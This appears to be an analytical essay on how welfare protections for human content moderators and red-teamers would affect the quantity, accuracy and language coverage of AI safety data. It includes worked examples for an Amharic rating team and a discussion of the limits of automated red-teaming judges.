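UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* sets out eight demands, based on a survey of 206 moderators and more than 40 interviews. Perrigo (2025), in *Global Safety Rules Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers*, presents them as protection for people whose reviews help train AI. Most of the demands could also apply to red-teamers.

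The union wants job descriptions to state plainly that the work involves harmful content. Such a warning will put some applicants off, but fewer people should then quit in their first month, after the vendor has paid to train them. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive material and still attracted 117 people for 20 places, though the places were for a single paid session rather than a job.

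They also turned away seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma. A vendor could easily replace seven English speakers, but might struggle to replace seven Tigrinya speakers. Someone who fled the war in Tigray may be unusually good at recognising a veiled threat, but may also have especially good reasons to decline the work.

A right to refuse particular tasks has a similar drawback. In a sample of 1,000 conversations from the Anthropic project, where workers chose their own topics, child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects. Workers may have avoided them, or may have thought of insults and violence first. Either way, a lab that lets workers choose their topics can end up with little data on some of the most serious harms.

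Refusals can also change the majority verdict. Suppose six of ten raters would call a borderline answer harmful and four would not. If three of the six decline to rate that kind of material, the remaining raters vote four to three that the answer is acceptable. The lab could mistake this for a change in people's views, when the verdict changed only because some raters declined.

The people who stay may also have to do more of the work. One moderator told UNI Global Union that a team leader gave all the sexually explicit content to a single worker who seemed good at it. Two others could switch off the worst material, but then they received few or no tasks and no pay for that time. The right to refuse would only be useful if vendors kept paying people who refuse and hired enough others to share the work. Vendors should also record how often people decline each topic, so that the lab knows which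 topics have too little data.

### Halving the exposure of an Amharic team

Limits on exposure would affect the amount of data most directly. Suppose ten people each rate ten harmful Amharic answers an hour, four hours a day. Together they produce 400 ratings a day. If a court limits them to two hours a day, they produce 200, and the vendor needs ten more people to make up the difference.

Better-rested staff might recover part of the loss. In the next table, which uses invented figures, they work 10 per cent faster and make fewer mistakes. Three people leave each year instead of six, and each departure means losing two months of one person's output.

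| | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per person per day on harmful material | 4 | 2 |
| Ratings per person per hour | 10 | 11 |
| Team's daily ratings at full strength | 400 | 220 |
| Output lost through departures | 10% | 5% |
| Actual daily ratings | 360 | 209 |
| Wrong ratings | 10% | 8% |
| Equivalent number of perfect ratings | about 230 | about 147 |

The last row uses the formula for randomly flipped labels. The team now produces about 64 per cent as much useful information as before, so the vendor would need 16 people to match its old output, or 20 if the improvements never appear.

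Each person has two hours a day free for other work, such as checking the grammar of harmless Amharic answers, so the wage bill need not double if the vendor has enough of that work. Recruitment is harder, because the vendor has to find and train at least six more people who know Amharic and Ethiopian politics. But they would bring experience of other regions and dialects, which could improve coverage.

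UNI Global Union wants a stricter limit of one hour a day and five hours a week for the worst content. The red-teamers in the *AURA* survey typically spent 15 hours a week with the material they tested. If all of that material counted as the worst content, the limit would cut their time with it by two thirds.

How a vendor spreads the hours also matters. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often. This suggests whole days away from it might help more than shorter daily sessions. But *AURA* links long unbroken sessions to poor sleep, which is a reason not to squeeze a week's work into two days. A vendor could try both schedules with the same weekly hours and compare workers' health and accuracy.

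Blurring images is another way to reduce exposure without cutting hours. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they often turned it off because they needed to see details and because it slowed them down, which hurt their performance scores. A court order to blur images might therefore achieve very little if it left the speed targets unchanged.

### Care, job security and freedom to speak

Psychiatric care may improve workers' health more than it improves the data. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed, whether or not they used the services. A moderator quoted by UNI Global Union said the company's therapist only assessed whether people were still fit to work.

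Independent care could reduce output in the short run, since a psychiatrist free of the employer's influence might tell some people to stop working. A lab should probably accept this, because people who keep working may come to label severe material as mild. One moderator in *AURA* said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" one's judgment. Access to support is also uneven, and one interviewee who did red-teaming said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors".

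Job security is more likely to improve accuracy. Permanent raters have time to learn the instructions and the slang, and they can question a bad rule without fearing for their jobs. But a small permanent staff may keep finding the same kinds of failure. *When Testing AI Tests Us* acknowledges that project-based hiring brings in a wider range of people, who can find unexpected problems. A vendor could employ a permanent core team and add short-term specialists with the same pay and medical cover.

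Under UNI Global Union's modest demand on confidentiality, companies could still keep their clients' content secret but could not stop workers from discussing their health, treatment or working conditions. A red-teamer could say she had to rate 200 violent answers a day, without revealing how anyone obtained them. This change would hardly affect the amount of data, but it could make the data more accurate if public complaints exposed impossible quotas. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also suggests that red-teamers from different companies could support one another by discussing how the work affects them.

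### Whose idea of harm?

Coverage also depends on who does the rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to their backgrounds and stated values, and focuses on topics where people are likely to disagree. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), but all were English speakers. A lab can use data like this to learn how opinions vary between countries, but not to check whether its model recognises an insult in Kikuyu.

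Studies of AI-generated images have found that ratings differ between groups even within one language. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Black raters agreed more closely than others with policy-based judgments about bias, while Latino raters disagreed more about explicit content. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that White and non-White annotators gave different harm scores. The difference was small, but it hardly changed when the researchers removed images that depicted race or nationality. People's backgrounds can evidently affect their ratings of material that isn't about their own group.

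The groups may differ in how well they distinguish mild harm from severe harm, as well as in strictness. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes ways to measure how each group's ratings change as harm becomes more severe. A lab can adjust for a group that rates everything a point higher. But if a group gives a mild insult and a call to violence the same score, no simple adjustment will help, and the lab may need raters who understand the material better.

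Background explains only part of the disagreement. Three reviewers and the original red-teamer, all in the United States, judged whether each of the Anthropic attacks had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A lab that hires one person from each country to represent that country will therefore confuse personal opinion with culture.

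*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) uses several raters for each language and has them judge separately whether an answer is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate. Its Indian team had four raters each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, so losing even one Tamil rater would remove a quarter of the judgments in that language.

None of these studies tested safety ratings in Amharic, Tigrinya or Swahili, so they cannot show how much harmful content in African languages outside raters would miss, even with a translation. A lab could measure this by having local raters and its usual team rate the same few hundred answers.

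### What a lab loses when the work moves

If a ruling makes protection expensive in Nairobi, a vendor might look for Amharic speakers elsewhere, but speaking the language may not be enough. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether AI judges detect cultural errors, accepted only native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. *Jury Duty* (2026) required annotators to spend at least ten hours a week on the relevant country's social media. An Ethiopian who emigrated 20 years ago might meet neither requirement.

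The move can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the Nairobi team marked 30 per cent of a model's answers as harmful and a new team elsewhere marks 20 per cent. The model may have improved, or the new raters may be missing things. The lab can tell which if both teams rate the same 500 answers before the old one leaves, but not if the contract ends too abruptly for them to do so.

A team's informal knowledge is harder to transfer than its written instructions. The instructions may list banned words, but experienced raters also remember which harmless-looking phrases turned out to be threats and why they decided a difficult case as they did. A court could require a handover period, which would give workers more notice and also protect the data.

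### What can automation replace?

Labs could avoid many of these costs by having models do the work. In automated red-teaming, one model writes test messages, the model under test replies, and a judge model scores the replies for harm. The system then produces more messages like those that drew harmful replies. It can run thousands of tests overnight, so it is well suited to checking whether a known problem has come back.

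An automated red-teaming system can only find harmful replies that its judge model detects. If the judge model misses a Tigrinya slur, it scores the reply as harmless and the system moves on to something else. Running more tests won't help, because the system still records the successful attack as a failure.

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 automated conversations in Amharic and 100 of them contain something harmful. The automated judge catches 40 of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so people review 238 conversations instead of 10,000. But 60 harmful ones remain among the 9,762 that nobody reads. A reviewer who checked those at random would find about one harmful conversation in every 163.

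Automation also leaves people with a higher proportion of harmful material. In this example, about 17 per cent of the flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 1 per cent of all conversations. Someone who reviews fewer conversations could still see more harm in an hour, so a limit based on the number of items would protect her less than one based on their content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* raises the related concern that people may be left to produce the fringe and disturbing material that automated methods handle badly.

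The case for human judgment is strongest where harm is subtle or local. Kim and colleagues cite research in which human red teams were better at uncovering stereotypes that depend on context or culture. They also cite evidence that members of a targeted group rate the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders do. *Jury Duty*, which used 626 pairs of generated images, reports failures by AI judges when the cultural context is ambiguous.

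Some of the evidence is ageing. Models have improved enormously since 2023, when workers in *AURA* said that no automation could do their nuanced work. A lab should test its current automated judge in each language rather than rely on the workers' confidence or its own. The test still requires a set of answers that local people have rated carefully. For a language where the judge does well, a few dozen hours of human work a month might be enough, well within even the union's strict limits.
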